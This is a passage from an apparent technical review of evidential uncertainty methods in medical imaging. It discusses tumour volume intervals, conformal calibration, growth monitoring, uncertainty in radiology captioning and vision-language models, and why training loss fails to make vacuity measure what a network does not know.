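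A neuroradiologist also rated how hard each test tumour was to outline. The intervals tended to be wider for harder tumours, but the difference was not significant, which the team attributes to having too few very hard cases. The finding that the uncertainty maps match ambiguous regions is based on visual comparison, including four difficult cases shown in the preprint. The maps highlight places such as the border between a tumour and a large vein that also brightens with contrast agent.

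An interval can also cover the true volume when the outline is in the wrong place. A few test scans had a Dice score of zero, meaning the predicted outline did not overlap the tumour. If a network misses a 2 mL tumour and outlines 2 mL of vein instead, the predicted volume is still correct.

### Width and calibration

An interval from zero to the volume of the head would cover every tumour, so coverage means little without the width. The preprint plots an interval for each test scan but does not give an average width for any method. The mixed ensemble's intervals may well be wider than the single-design ensemble's. The team saw scans on which the SWIN UNETR and DiNTS networks failed and the SegResNets succeeded, and the reverse. One network whose output differs from the others is enough to widen the interval. If so, some of the rise in coverage from 87% to 93% came from wider intervals.

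Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *TriadNet*, reported both measures for brain tumours. Their network has three output branches, each trained with a different penalty on missed and surplus tissue, so it draws a strict, a central and an inclusive mask in one pass. They compared it with dropout and other methods after correcting every method's intervals on 200 patients set aside for this. For dropout, the corrected interval is $[\mu-q\sigma,\ \mu+q\sigma]$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of 20 sampled volumes, and $q$ is the factor that gives the intended coverage on those 200 patients. The table shows the results on 400 test patients for a target coverage of 90%.

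| | Dropout: coverage | Dropout: width | TriadNet: coverage | TriadNet: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necrotic core | 95.6% | 20.6 mL | 93.4% | 13.7 mL |
| Oedema | 90.0% | 32.0 mL | 91.6% | 30.2 mL |
| Enhancing tumour | 93.5% | 10.0 mL | 94.2% | 8.9 mL |

Corrected dropout reached the target on all three tissues, and the methods differed mostly in interval width. In the UCSF study, correcting the dropout intervals on the 331 validation scans might also have brought their coverage close to 95%. The useful comparison would then have been which method reached that coverage with the narrowest intervals.

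Conformal prediction is a more formal version of this correction, and it comes with a guarantee. For each patient $i$ in a calibration set, the method measures how far the true volume $Y_i$ falls outside the interval $[l_i, u_i]$:

$$s_i=\max(l_i-Y_i,\; Y_i-u_i)$$

The score is negative if the true volume is inside the interval. To get 90% coverage from 99 calibration patients, the method takes the 90th smallest score, $q$, and changes each new interval to $[l-q,\ u+q]$. If $q$ is 1.2 mL, the interval of 8.0 to 11.0 mL becomes 6.8 to 12.2 mL. The coverage guarantee holds for any network, however poor, but only as an average over patients. It also requires the new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, as *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images* (2024) notes. In practice, this means that both groups come from the same mix of scanners and diseases.

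A change of hospital can break that condition. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran, 2026) calibrated on 66 brain tumour patients and tested on 73 from other institutions. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered only 78% of the oedema volumes. The researchers then gave more weight to calibration patients whose scans resembled the new ones, calibrated the two ends of the interval separately, and added a margin for each tissue. The adjusted intervals covered 66 of 73 volumes (90%) for each of the three tissues. Coverage rose for oedema and the necrotic core, but fell from 97% for enhancing tumour. The adjusted intervals had average widths of 3.6 mL for the necrotic core, 16.8 mL for oedema and 5.1 mL for enhancing tumour. Each 90% figure is compatible with true coverage anywhere from 81% to 96%, and the researchers acknowledge that 73 patients are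 too few to distinguish this method from a simpler variant with narrower intervals and coverage of 85% to 89%. The paper reports the counts, ranges and widths together. The UCSF results would have been much easier to judge if they had been reported the same way.

Methods with valid coverage can produce intervals of quite different widths. *COMPASS* (2025) compared six conformal methods for measuring areas in medical images. On one set of images, the average 95% interval ranged from 4,408 to 6,297 square pixels across the methods. Methods that treat the network as a black box generally give wide intervals, according to *Efficient Conformal Volumetry for Template-Based Segmentation* (2026). This suggests using evidential uncertainty to supply the initial interval, which a conformal step would then correct. If vacuity or network disagreement tracks error, the corrected intervals should be narrower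 than those from simpler starting points, but the UCSF study did not test this.

### Whether a tumour has grown

Monitoring requires an interval for the change between two scans, not only for each volume. If each volume has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors on the two scans have a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of the error in the change is

$$\sigma_{\text{change}}=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

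Strand and colleagues re-outlined 20 of their meningiomas and found a median margin of error of about 9%. If the errors on the two scans are unrelated, the margin for the change is about 13%, just below their 15% cut-off for growth. With a correlation of 0.8, it is below 6%. A network that always includes the same stretch of vein repeats its error on every scan, so the error cancels when a doctor compares the scans. A new scanner or thicker slices would make the errors less correlated.

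The interval of 8.0 to 11.0 mL in the earlier example is about 16% either side of the central volume. If the errors in two scans were unrelated, the margin for the change in volume between them would be about 22%, so a doctor could not distinguish growth of 15% from noise. The 40% increase that defines progression in the volumetric criteria from the Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology group, which *Transient Enlargement in Meningiomas Treated with Stereotactic Radiotherapy* (Maksoud, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) applied to 69 tumours, would exceed this margin. The preprint shows the volumes and intervals for one patient followed after surgery, but it does not test whether the intervals separate true growth from measurement error.

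Small tumours are the hardest to monitor, and many meningiomas under observation are small. Their median volume at diagnosis was 2.6 mL in the study by Strand and colleagues. *Defining tumor growth in vestibular schwannomas* reports how closely five observers agreed when they outlined 100 of these benign tumours of the balance nerve. Their limits of agreement were 26.8% of the volume for the smallest quarter of tumours and 7.3% for the largest. *Towards clinical implementation of automated segmentation of vestibular schwannomas* compared networks with such human limits on 100 tumours. Volumes from a network trained at one centre fell within the limits for 44 tumours, and those from a network trained at several centres did so for 73. The automatic volumes were mostly too large. A constant bias would matter little for measuring growth if the same software measured every scan, but a change in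 volume caused by switching software could be mistaken for growth.

Unreviewed volumes produce false alarms. In *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without artificial intelligence-measured longitudinal volume*, Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues (2026) measured slow-growing brain tumours over time with commercial software and applied a statistical test for a sudden change in volume. When physicians had corrected the outlines, the test found growth a median of 21 months before radiologists had reported it. Without correction, it flagged growth in 4 of 16 stable cases and missed it in 4 of 48 growing ones. The corrected volumes were also the standard for deciding which cases were stable, and one listed affiliation is the software's maker, so the comparison somewhat favours the product. The test used a single volume from each scan. A reliable interval might have prevented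 some of the four false alarms, and a group with evidential intervals could check this.

Even a perfect measurement of volume would leave some decisions open. In the study by Maksoud and colleagues, five meningiomas crossed the 40% threshold after radiotherapy, but three of them had only swollen and later shrank. An interval around the volume cannot distinguish swelling from growth, because both are real changes in size.

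Guennoun and colleagues did not measure whether their intervals change what doctors decide. In the university's announcement, *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?* (Krigel), senior researcher Andreas Rauschecker calls for data from several centres and outlines from several experts. Outlines from several experts matter for the 93% because each "true" volume in the test came from a single reference outline. If another expert had drawn a tumour 10% larger, a narrow interval could contain one expert's volume and miss the other's.

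## Captions and radiology reports

Other doctors usually learn about a tumour's outline and volume from sentences in a radiology report, and some models now write such sentences directly from the image. A captioning model chooses each word from a vocabulary of thousands of entries, whereas the segmentation networks described so far choose between a few classes at each voxel. Captioning errors are also harder to define, because two sentences with almost no words in common can both describe a chest X-ray correctly.

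### One word among thousands

Zheng and Yu treat each choice of a word as a classification with one class per word. Their network outputs evidence for every word, and each word gets the usual added 1. If the vocabulary has $V$ words and all the evidence $e$ is for one of them, the expected probability of that word and the vacuity are

$$\hat p=\frac{e+1}{e+V},\qquad u=\frac{V}{e+V}$$

If a network chooses among 1,000 words and assigns evidence of 1,000 to the correct word and none to the others, the correct word's expected probability is 1,001/2,000, or about 0.5, and the vacuity is 0.5. The other half of the probability is spread over the 999 words with no evidence. In a yes-or-no prediction, the same evidence would give an expected probability of 0.999 and a vacuity of 0.002. With 1,000 words, the network needs evidence of 8,990 to give the correct word a probability of 0.9, and 98,900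 for 0.99.

This does little harm if the model always takes the most probable word, since the correct word is still 1,001 times as likely as any other. But Zheng and Yu generate captions by nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the set in this example would contain the correct word and 799 others, and the model would draw one of the others 44% of the time. That would make the captions gibberish, so their network must output much more evidence than in this example. Their paper doesn't report the vocabulary size or typical amounts of evidence.

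A smaller prior weight would remove most of the problem. If the 1,000 words shared a total prior weight of 2 instead of the usual 1,000, evidence of 1,000 for the correct word would give it a probability of 0.998.

Changing the prior weight would not help with synonyms. A sentence about an enlarged heart can begin with "heart" or "cardiac". If the network has evidence of 4,000 for each, the dissonance is 0.89, although either word can lead to a correct sentence. If it has evidence of 8,000 for "left" when the abnormality is on the right, the dissonance is zero and the vacuity is still 0.11. A map of doubtful words would then highlight the harmless choice of wording and miss the dangerous error.

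### Choosing which keywords to ask about

Zheng and Yu avoid both problems for the most important terms by having the network make yes-or-no keyword predictions before it generates any text. A keyword might be "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). The system asks a user about the eight keywords it is most uncertain about, writes several candidate captions using the answers, lets the user pick the best one, and trains on this feedback.

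To choose the eight keywords, it needs a single score that combines vacuity and dissonance. Let $b_1$ be the larger of a keyword's two beliefs and $b_2$ the smaller, and let $p$ be the share of keyword predictions that the model gets right on validation images. With probability $p$, the larger belief belongs to the correct answer, and otherwise the smaller one does. The belief in the correct answer is therefore $p\,b_1+(1-p)\,b_2$ on average. Zheng and Yu call the remainder the expected wrong belief:

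$$\text{EWB}=1-p\,b_1-(1-p)\,b_2$$

With two classes, the dissonance formula simplifies to $2b_2$, twice the smaller belief. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1, so $b_1 = 1-\text{vac}-\tfrac12\text{diss}$. Substituting both gives

$$\text{EWB}=(1-p)+p\cdot\text{vac}+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\cdot\text{diss}$$

For example, with an accuracy of 0.8 and beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1, the vacuity is 0.3 and the dissonance is 0.2, so the expected wrong belief is 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.50. The original definition also gives 1 − 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.50.

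Because $p$ is the same for every keyword, only the vacuity and dissonance terms affect the ranking. Zheng and Yu scale their weights to sum to 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{p}{2p-0.5}\,\text{vac}+\frac{p-0.5}{2p-0.5}\,\text{diss}$$

Vacuity gets a weight of 0.86 and dissonance 0.14 at 60% accuracy, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 at 80%. Zheng and Yu describe this as a learning schedule that gives more weight to conflicting evidence as the model improves, but even at 100% accuracy, vacuity would get twice the weight of dissonance.

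The score behaves differently from an ordinary probability. A keyword with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1 has an expected probability of 0.75 and, at 80% accuracy, a score of 0.27. A keyword with beliefs of 0.70 and 0.28 has an expected probability of 0.71 but a score of 0.17. A system that asked about the keyword with the probability closest to one half would choose the second, which has conflicting evidence, but this system chooses the first, which has little evidence.

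The derivation of "expected wrong belief" uses one accuracy for all keywords, so it assumes that a prediction with a leading belief of 0.99 is wrong as often as one with a leading belief of 0.51. That assumption is false if uncertainty tracks error. The formula is a reasonable way to combine two kinds of uncertainty, but despite the name, its derivation gives no reason to think that the highest-scoring keywords are the ones the model gets wrong.

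Zheng and Yu also state a version for more than two classes, in which a similar sum is an upper bound on the expected wrong belief. The inequality seems to be reversed. With beliefs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.8, the sum is 0.48 but the expected wrong belief is 0.56. This does not affect the keyword queries, which need only the exact two-class result.

### Writing the caption and learning from the user

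The caption generator receives the image features and each keyword's numerical representation multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 if the user approved the keyword and 0 if the user rejected it. If the system did not ask about a keyword, its weight is 1 minus its score when its expected probability is above one half, and 0 otherwise. The keyword with a score of 0.27 would have a weight of 0.73.

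Uncertainty has a similar role when the model updates itself. The user's answers and chosen caption serve as correct labels. To avoid overfitting to so few labels, the system also trains on its own predictions for the other keywords and on the captions the user did not choose. It gives uncertain predictions less weight, so it matters whether uncertainty tracks error. If the model wrongly assigns "cardiomegaly" to a normal heart with an uncertainty score of 0.05, and the keyword is not one of the eight, the model trains on its own mistake at 95% of full weight.

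Zheng and Yu tested the system on a public set of chest X-rays with their reports (IU X-Ray) and on PEIR Gross, a set of teaching photographs of diseased organs and tissue. Each image typically had three to five keywords, out of more than 50 possible ones. The model trained on 40% of each dataset and then went through four rounds of feedback, each on another 10%, which left 20% for testing. Simulated users gave the feedback by approving exactly the keywords listed in the dataset and choosing the candidate caption with the highest METEOR score.

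METEOR measures how well a caption's words match a reference caption, accounting for synonyms and word order, and runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score combines the share of predicted keywords that are correct with the share of correct keywords that the model predicted. The table compares the full system with versions that use other uncertainty estimates. Bayes by Backprop learns a probability distribution over the network's weights and samples from it.

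| | Keyword F1, pathology | Keyword F1, X-ray | METEOR, pathology | METEOR, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.766 | 0.591 | 0.156 | 0.162 |
| Plain evidential learning | 0.757 | 0.577 | 0.152 | 0.163 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.746 | 0.575 | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.739 | 0.568 | 0.147 | 0.157 |

Compared with plain evidential learning, separating vacuity from dissonance raised METEOR by 0.004 on the pathology images and lowered it by 0.001 on the X-rays. Zheng and Yu report no spread over repeated runs, so both differences could be chance. The evidential versions beat the two sampling methods on every measure in the table, but by small margins. The number of questions mattered more than how they were chosen. On pathology images, METEOR was 0.141 with four questions, 0.156 with eight and 0.158 with twelve.

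No experiment tested whether the uncertain keywords, or the uncertain words in captions, were more often wrong. The dataset gives the correct answer for every keyword on every test image, so the keyword test would have needed only an area under the ROC curve for each uncertainty measure. Zheng and Yu show a few captions before and after the feedback rounds, and the vacuity of the key medical terms falls while the dissonance sometimes does not. They expected this, but a network can also become more certain of its mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on heart and prostate scans, uncertainty that marked errors fairly well was of little use for choosing training data, so a gain from asking about uncertain keywords does not show that the uncertainty tracks errors.

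### Why word overlap misses clinical errors

Suppose the reference report contains "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax is seen", meaning that there is neither fluid nor air around the lung, and the model leaves out "no". A common measure called ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences. In its balanced form, if that sequence has $L$ words and the sentences have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

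$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The faulty sentence shares six words with the reference, so it scores 12/13, or 0.92, although it reports two conditions the patient does not have. "Both pleural spaces are clear" is correct but scores 0.17 because it shares only the word "pleural". BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words, gives the faulty sentence 0.85 and the correct one zero.

Several measures are meant to compare the clinical content instead. CheXbert labels which findings a chest X-ray report describes as present or absent, so researchers can compare the labels of two reports. RadGraph extracts anatomical terms, observations and the relations between them. GREEN is a language model trained to count six types of error. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists these as a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan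 that the reference does not make, and an omitted comparison. It also reports that GREEN's reliability drops sharply outside radiology reports.

Clinical and word-overlap measures can rank the same models differently. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, compared their report generator with an earlier one, CURV, on a large set of chest X-rays. CURV had the higher METEOR score (30.4 against 28.7, out of 100), but the new model scored better on all five CheXbert and RadGraph measures. Clinical measures can also overstate a model's performance. The new model's CheXbert accuracy was 79%, but its F1 score, averaged over findings with equal weight for rare and common ones, was only 14%. A model can reach high accuracy by mostly reporting that rare findings are absent.

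Researchers check the measures against radiologists' judgments. According to *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), the RadEvalX dataset pairs 100 chest X-ray reports with generated ones, and two radiologists agreed on the number of significant and insignificant errors in each generated report, across eight categories. A larger test set, ReXErr, contains 8,723 sentences with a deliberately inserted error and 10,790 without one. Such datasets could also be used to test word-level uncertainty.

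Reading the reports is slower but hard to replace. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), clinicians checked generated reports for 22 X-ray examinations. An early round found errors about medical devices in three cases and about location or side in another three. The paper's method reduced some kinds of unsupported statement, but errors remained frequent. The researchers also counted keywords but warned that these counts were not error rates, because a keyword can appear in a negated phrase.

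### Evidence in newer captioning and vision-language models

Three methods from 2026 extend evidential uncertainty to models that connect images with text. Two use medical images, but their main results are caption overlap and classification accuracy. The third compares its uncertainty scores with wrong answers, but on everyday images.

*Semi-supervised medical image captioning via anatomical collaborative evidence network* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACE-Net, which describes endoscopic images of the ear, nose and throat. Glare, fluid and motion blur are common in such images, and a captioning model may mistake them for disease. The dataset had 7,328 images from one hospital in Ya'an, China, and only 1,011 of them had a written description.

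ACE-Net outputs two evidence values for each keyword, as Zheng and Yu's system does, and multiplies the keyword's representation by 1 minus its uncertainty before generating text. It replaces the usual vacuity of $2/S$ with

$$u=\frac{C}{S+C}$$

where $C$ is the number of keywords. Zhou and colleagues chose this to stabilise training when evidence is scarce, but it makes the uncertainty of one keyword depend on how many others are on the list. With 50 keywords, a keyword with evidence of 98 would have a vacuity of 0.02 and an ACE-Net uncertainty of 0.33. With 10 keywords, the same evidence would give 0.09. The method also trains the keyword predictions with cross-entropy. If that loss applies to the expected probability, it is indifferent to the amount of evidence behind it, and the caption loss would largely determine the uncertainty. The value would then be closer to a learned filter setting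 than to a measure of doubt.

On 102 test images, ACE-Net reached a BLEU-4 score of 0.75 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.87. These are far higher than typical scores for chest X-ray reports, probably because one department's descriptions repeat the same phrases. This repetition also makes a high score weak evidence of clinical accuracy, since a wrong "no" or "left" changes only one word in a mostly standard description.

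Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-as-Evidence*, start from a vision-language model that measures how closely an image matches a written description of each class. Softmax turns the similarities into scores $p_k$, which tend to be overconfident. Xie and colleagues train a small additional network to predict a single number for each image, the evidence strength $\lambda$, and set

$$\alpha_k=\lambda\,p_k+1$$

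With four classes and a top softmax score of 0.97, an evidence strength of 36 gives an expected probability of 0.90 and a vacuity of 0.1. A strength of 4 gives 0.61 and 0.5. The additional network learns to output a low strength for images that the model classifies badly and a high strength when the softmax scores are concentrated on one class. These goals conflict when the model is confidently wrong. If the softmax score is 0.97 for a wrong class and 0.01 for the correct one, the error term pushes the strength towards about 0.2 and the confidence term pushes it towards about 6.

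The method classifies images and does not write captions. Xie and colleagues used it to choose which images experts should label next. Over five rounds, the selection shifted from vacuity to dissonance, which had all the weight in the last round. After labelling 20% of the training images, the average accuracy over ten medical datasets was 82.6%, against 77.8% for the best alternative. They reported calibration error only for one set of brain MRI scans, where it was 0.021, compared with 0.036 and 0.116 for two rivals without temperature scaling. They calculated it from the expected probability, so this does not show whether misclassified scans had higher vacuity or dissonance.

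*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares evidential uncertainty with error. Without retraining, its method, EUQ, uses the last layer of an existing model to calculate how strongly each internal feature supports or opposes each word. A total weight of $w$ for or against a word becomes a belief of $1-e^{-w}$, so a weight of 2 becomes a belief of 0.86. Conflict is high when the same words have both strong support and strong opposition, and ignorance is high when there is little evidence against any word. EUQ averages both measures over the words of the answer. When it combines the support for different words, it represents ignorance by a single 1 instead of a 1 for each word, so a large vocabulary does not dilute the evidence as it does in a standard Dirichlet output.

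Across four models and a mixture of tests, the average area under the ROC curve for detecting bad outputs was 0.81 for conflict, 0.78 for ignorance, and 0.62 for semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers. Much of the advantage over semantic entropy came from unfamiliar images and images altered to deceive the model. On hallucinations, the errors most similar to a false finding in a report, conflict reached 0.76 and the ordinary entropy of the word probabilities 0.74. For one of the four models, semantic entropy detected hallucinations much better than conflict (0.78 against 0.61). The test images were not medical, and the method needs access to the model's internal values, which commercial services do not usually provide.

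### Comparing the meaning of several answers

Semantic entropy addresses the problem of synonyms directly. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $P(c)$ is the share of the probability that falls on group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

If six of ten answers report fluid on the left in various wordings, three report no fluid, and one reports fluid on the right, the entropy is 0.90, counting each answer equally. If all ten report no fluid in different wordings, the entropy is zero, although the dissonance of the individual words might be high. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) notes that the method works on models whose internals are hidden. However, it requires grouping the answers as well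 as the repeated generation that evidential learning was designed to avoid. It also misses any error that the model makes every time.

Liao and colleagues found that medical models often repeat an error because they rely on typical wording more than on the image. Their method, UniVRSE, asks the same question about the original image and a noisy copy. If $P$ and $P'$ are the group shares for the original and the noisy image, it takes the entropy of $\text{softmax}(2P-P')$. Suppose all ten answers about the original report fluid. If only two of ten do so for the noisy copy, the answer depended on the image, and the entropy is 0.25. If nine of ten still report fluid, the entropy is 0.54. But if all ten still do, only one group is left and the entropy is zero, so the method as written cannot flag the most extreme case of the problem it is meant to detect.

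To apply this to a whole report, Liao and colleagues split it into single claims, turned each claim into a question, and calculated the uncertainty of the answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked each claim against the radiologist's report. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for separating wrong claims from correct ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Word entropy is the highest entropy of any word in the answer.

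| | Share of claims wrong | Word entropy | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CheXpert Plus** | | | | |
| MedGemma | 25% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-Med | 75% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 30% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| **IU X-Ray** | | | | |
| MedGemma | 10% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-Med | 72% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 21% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

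In every row, comparing meanings worked better than looking at single words, which supports the concern about phrasing. But the results varied widely between datasets. On CheXpert Plus, all the methods were close to chance, and a radiologist who checked only the highlighted claims would miss many errors. The labels are also imperfect. About half of MedGemma's claims on that dataset concerned things the reference report did not mention, so they could not be checked against it. Evidential captioning still needs this kind of test, and Liao and colleagues did not include an evidential method.

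### Uncertainty where the model is weakest

The most direct test of whether uncertainty tracks error across types of medical image uses multiple-choice questions. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight uncertainty methods for visual question answering (VQA), including semantic entropy, on 12 vision-language models. It used 1,680 images, 210 from each of eight types such as MRI, endoscopy and microscope slides of tissue, with two to five options per question. All the methods work on finished models without retraining, so none was evidential in the sense of a network trained to output a Dirichlet distribution.

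Accuracy ranged from 34% to 47%. For 11 of the 12 models, the probability the model gave its chosen option was among the best ways to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it needs only one pass. For the most accurate model, this probability had an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for semantic entropy.

That model's uncertainty was most informative on MRI, where it answered 69% of the questions correctly. On tissue slides and endoscopy, where accuracy was 32% to 34%, none of the methods scored above about 0.6, and confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points.

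Guessing could explain only one of these two failures. With so few options, an accuracy of 32% is not far from chance. A model that guesses is right only by luck, so no uncertainty method could pick out its correct answers. But its confidence should still be low, and these models' confidence was not.

Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose, so an uncertainty threshold would not have warned a clinician. The correct answers that later changed had usually been more uncertain on the original question. For the most accurate model, that original uncertainty predicted these changes with an area under the curve of up to 0.80 when the extra option was added, and 0.65 when it replaced the correct answer. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones should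 guess less often. If uncertainty estimates improve with accuracy, they may be more useful in newer models, but still weakest on the image types those models handle worst.

Calibration alone is easier to fix. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight models on three medical datasets and found every model overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. One was 95% confident on average and right 65% of the time. Platt scaling, a correction similar to temperature scaling, reduced the calibration error of stated confidence on open questions from 0.42 to 0.04. It left the area under the ROC curve unchanged because it changes the scores without reordering them. Adding a signal that compares the model's behaviour on original and distorted images raised the area by 0.05 on average, and by 0.10 for stated confidence on open questions.

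### Doubt expressed in words

A report can also include the model's own estimate of its confidence. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model, but *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) found that language models checking reports for errors mostly rated their confidence 5 out of 5, whether or not the prompt told them to act as a radiologist. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes ConRad, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give a calibrated confidence score for the whole report or for each sentence. In a clinical evaluation, its report-level scores agreed well with clinicians' judgement. Sentence-level scores are more useful than word-level scores to a reader deciding what to check.

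Radiologists also express doubt deliberately, with phrases such as "may represent" or "cannot exclude", and *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) argues that automated systems should preserve this information. Such phrases make the uncertainty of an evidential captioning network harder to interpret. If a radiologist would write "possible pneumonia" about a blurred patch, a well-trained network should have strong evidence for the word "possible". Its vacuity would then be low even though the report expresses doubt, because vacuity reflects the evidence for the next word rather than for the patient's condition.

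Alijani and colleagues gave their brain tumour volume intervals, described earlier, to a language model that writes the report. A radiologist who did not know which reports had used the intervals rated how well the hedging matched the interval widths, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across ten cases, the rating rose from 2.1 without the intervals to 4.6 with them. The radiologist compared the wording with the interval's width and not with the error in the volume, so a report could score highly even if its interval was narrow and wrong.

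## Does the amount of evidence measure what a model does not know?

Sensoy and colleagues intended vacuity to measure how little a network knows about an image. If evidence worked like a count of similar training voxels, a network trained on 5,000 patients would assign the same voxel more evidence, and therefore lower vacuity, than one trained on 50. Several theoretical papers published since 2022 agree that training does not produce this kind of evidence. The practical importance of this is less clear, because a score can pick out errors without measuring ignorance.

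### Why the data term favours unlimited evidence

Take a type of voxel that experts label tumour 90% of the time and healthy the other 10%, perhaps because it lies on a blurred edge. If nothing in the image separates the two cases, the best prediction is 0.9. The digamma loss, averaged over many such voxels, is

$$0.9\,\big[\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_1)\big]+0.1\,\big[\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_2)\big]$$

The table compares Dirichlet distributions that all predict 0.9 but differ in total strength.

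| Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Digamma loss | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.2 | 0.383 | 0.196 |
| 90, 10 | 0.02 | 0.330 | 0.182 |
| 900, 100 | 0.002 | 0.326 | 0.180 |
| Infinite, in the ratio 9 to 1 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.180 |

More evidence always lowers the loss, even though the prediction stays the same. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The negative logarithm is a convex function, so its average over a spread of probabilities is never below its value at the average probability:

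$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_k\big]\;\ge\;-\log \mathbb{E}[p_k]=-\log\hat p_k$$

The two sides are equal only when the distribution has no spread, which requires infinite evidence. When the expected probabilities match the label proportions, the two sides differ by roughly $(K-1)/(2S)$, or 0.005 for the parameters 90 and 10. The squared error has the same problem, because its variance term shrinks as $S$ grows.

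This calculation does not depend on the number of training voxels. If a network has seen ten voxels of this type, nine of them tumour, the loss is still lowest when it predicts a tumour probability of 0.9 with infinite evidence. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) makes this argument with a coin. The distribution that minimises the loss is a single point at the observed share of heads, so the model's output indicates complete certainty after any number of tosses.

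### The penalty sets the amount

Only the penalty on evidence keeps the total finite. The simplest version penalises the evidence for every class, by adding $\lambda$ times the divergence between the predicted Dirichlet and the flat one. If a share $\eta_k$ of the labels belongs to class $k$, the average digamma loss is the expectation of $-\sum_k \eta_k\log p_k$. Adding the penalty and collecting terms gives

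$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\Big[D(\mathbf p\mid\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\Big\|\,D\big(\mathbf p\mid \mathbf 1+\boldsymbol\eta/\lambda\big)\Big]+\text{constant}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best parameters are $\alpha_k=1+\eta_k/\lambda$. The total evidence is then $1/\lambda$ for every voxel, and the vacuity is $K/(K+1/\lambda)$. The table shows the result for three types of voxel when there are two classes.

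| $\lambda$ | Always tumour | Tumour 90% of the time | Tumour 50% of the time | Vacuity of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1.9, 1.1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 11, 1 | 10, 2 | 6, 6 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 101, 1 | 91, 11 | 51, 51 | 0.02 |

Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the vacuity to about an eighth without any new scans, while adding 5,000 patients to the training set at the same $\lambda$ leaves it unchanged. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the network also predicts a tumour probability of 0.83 for the voxel that is tumour 90% of the time, because the 1s added to each class's evidence are still large compared with ten units of evidence.

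In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved this result for a wide class of evidential methods. They showed that several training objectives with different justifications all push the network towards the same fixed target. They then tested the prediction by training networks on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy on held-out data rose, but average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data, changed with $\lambda$.

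The formula also applies to the ultrasound audit by Song and colleagues, whose penalty covered every class and rose to a weight of 1. With ten classes, the ideal total strength is 11 for every image, so even an image whose class is never in doubt would get an expected probability of only 2/11, or 0.18, for that class. This is a practical reason to take confidence from the softmax scores, as Song and colleagues did.

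### The usual penalty exempts the correct class

The penalty of Sensoy and colleagues restrains only the evidence for wrong classes, so the formula above does not describe it exactly. For a voxel type that is always tumour, nothing limits the evidence for tumour. For a voxel type with mixed labels, each class is sometimes wrong, so the penalty restrains the evidence for both.

With two classes, the digamma loss and a penalty weight of 0.02, the best total strength is about 36 for a voxel that is tumour 90% of the time and about 28 for one that is tumour half the time. The corresponding vacuities are 0.055 and 0.072, compared with zero for a voxel that is always tumour. These figures leave out the Dice loss and the other terms that segmentation networks add, so they are not predictions for any published model. But they suggest that in familiar tissue vacuity rises as the labels become more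 mixed, so it follows the ambiguity of the labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

This may be why vacuity can mark errors along a blurred boundary, as it did in Tan and colleagues' heart and prostate scans. Networks often mislabel ambiguous voxels, and this penalty encourages a network to assign those voxels less evidence. This reasoning does not support the claim that vacuity shows where the network needs more training data, which is consistent with the result of Tan and colleagues' active learning test.

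### What the 2022 theorems established

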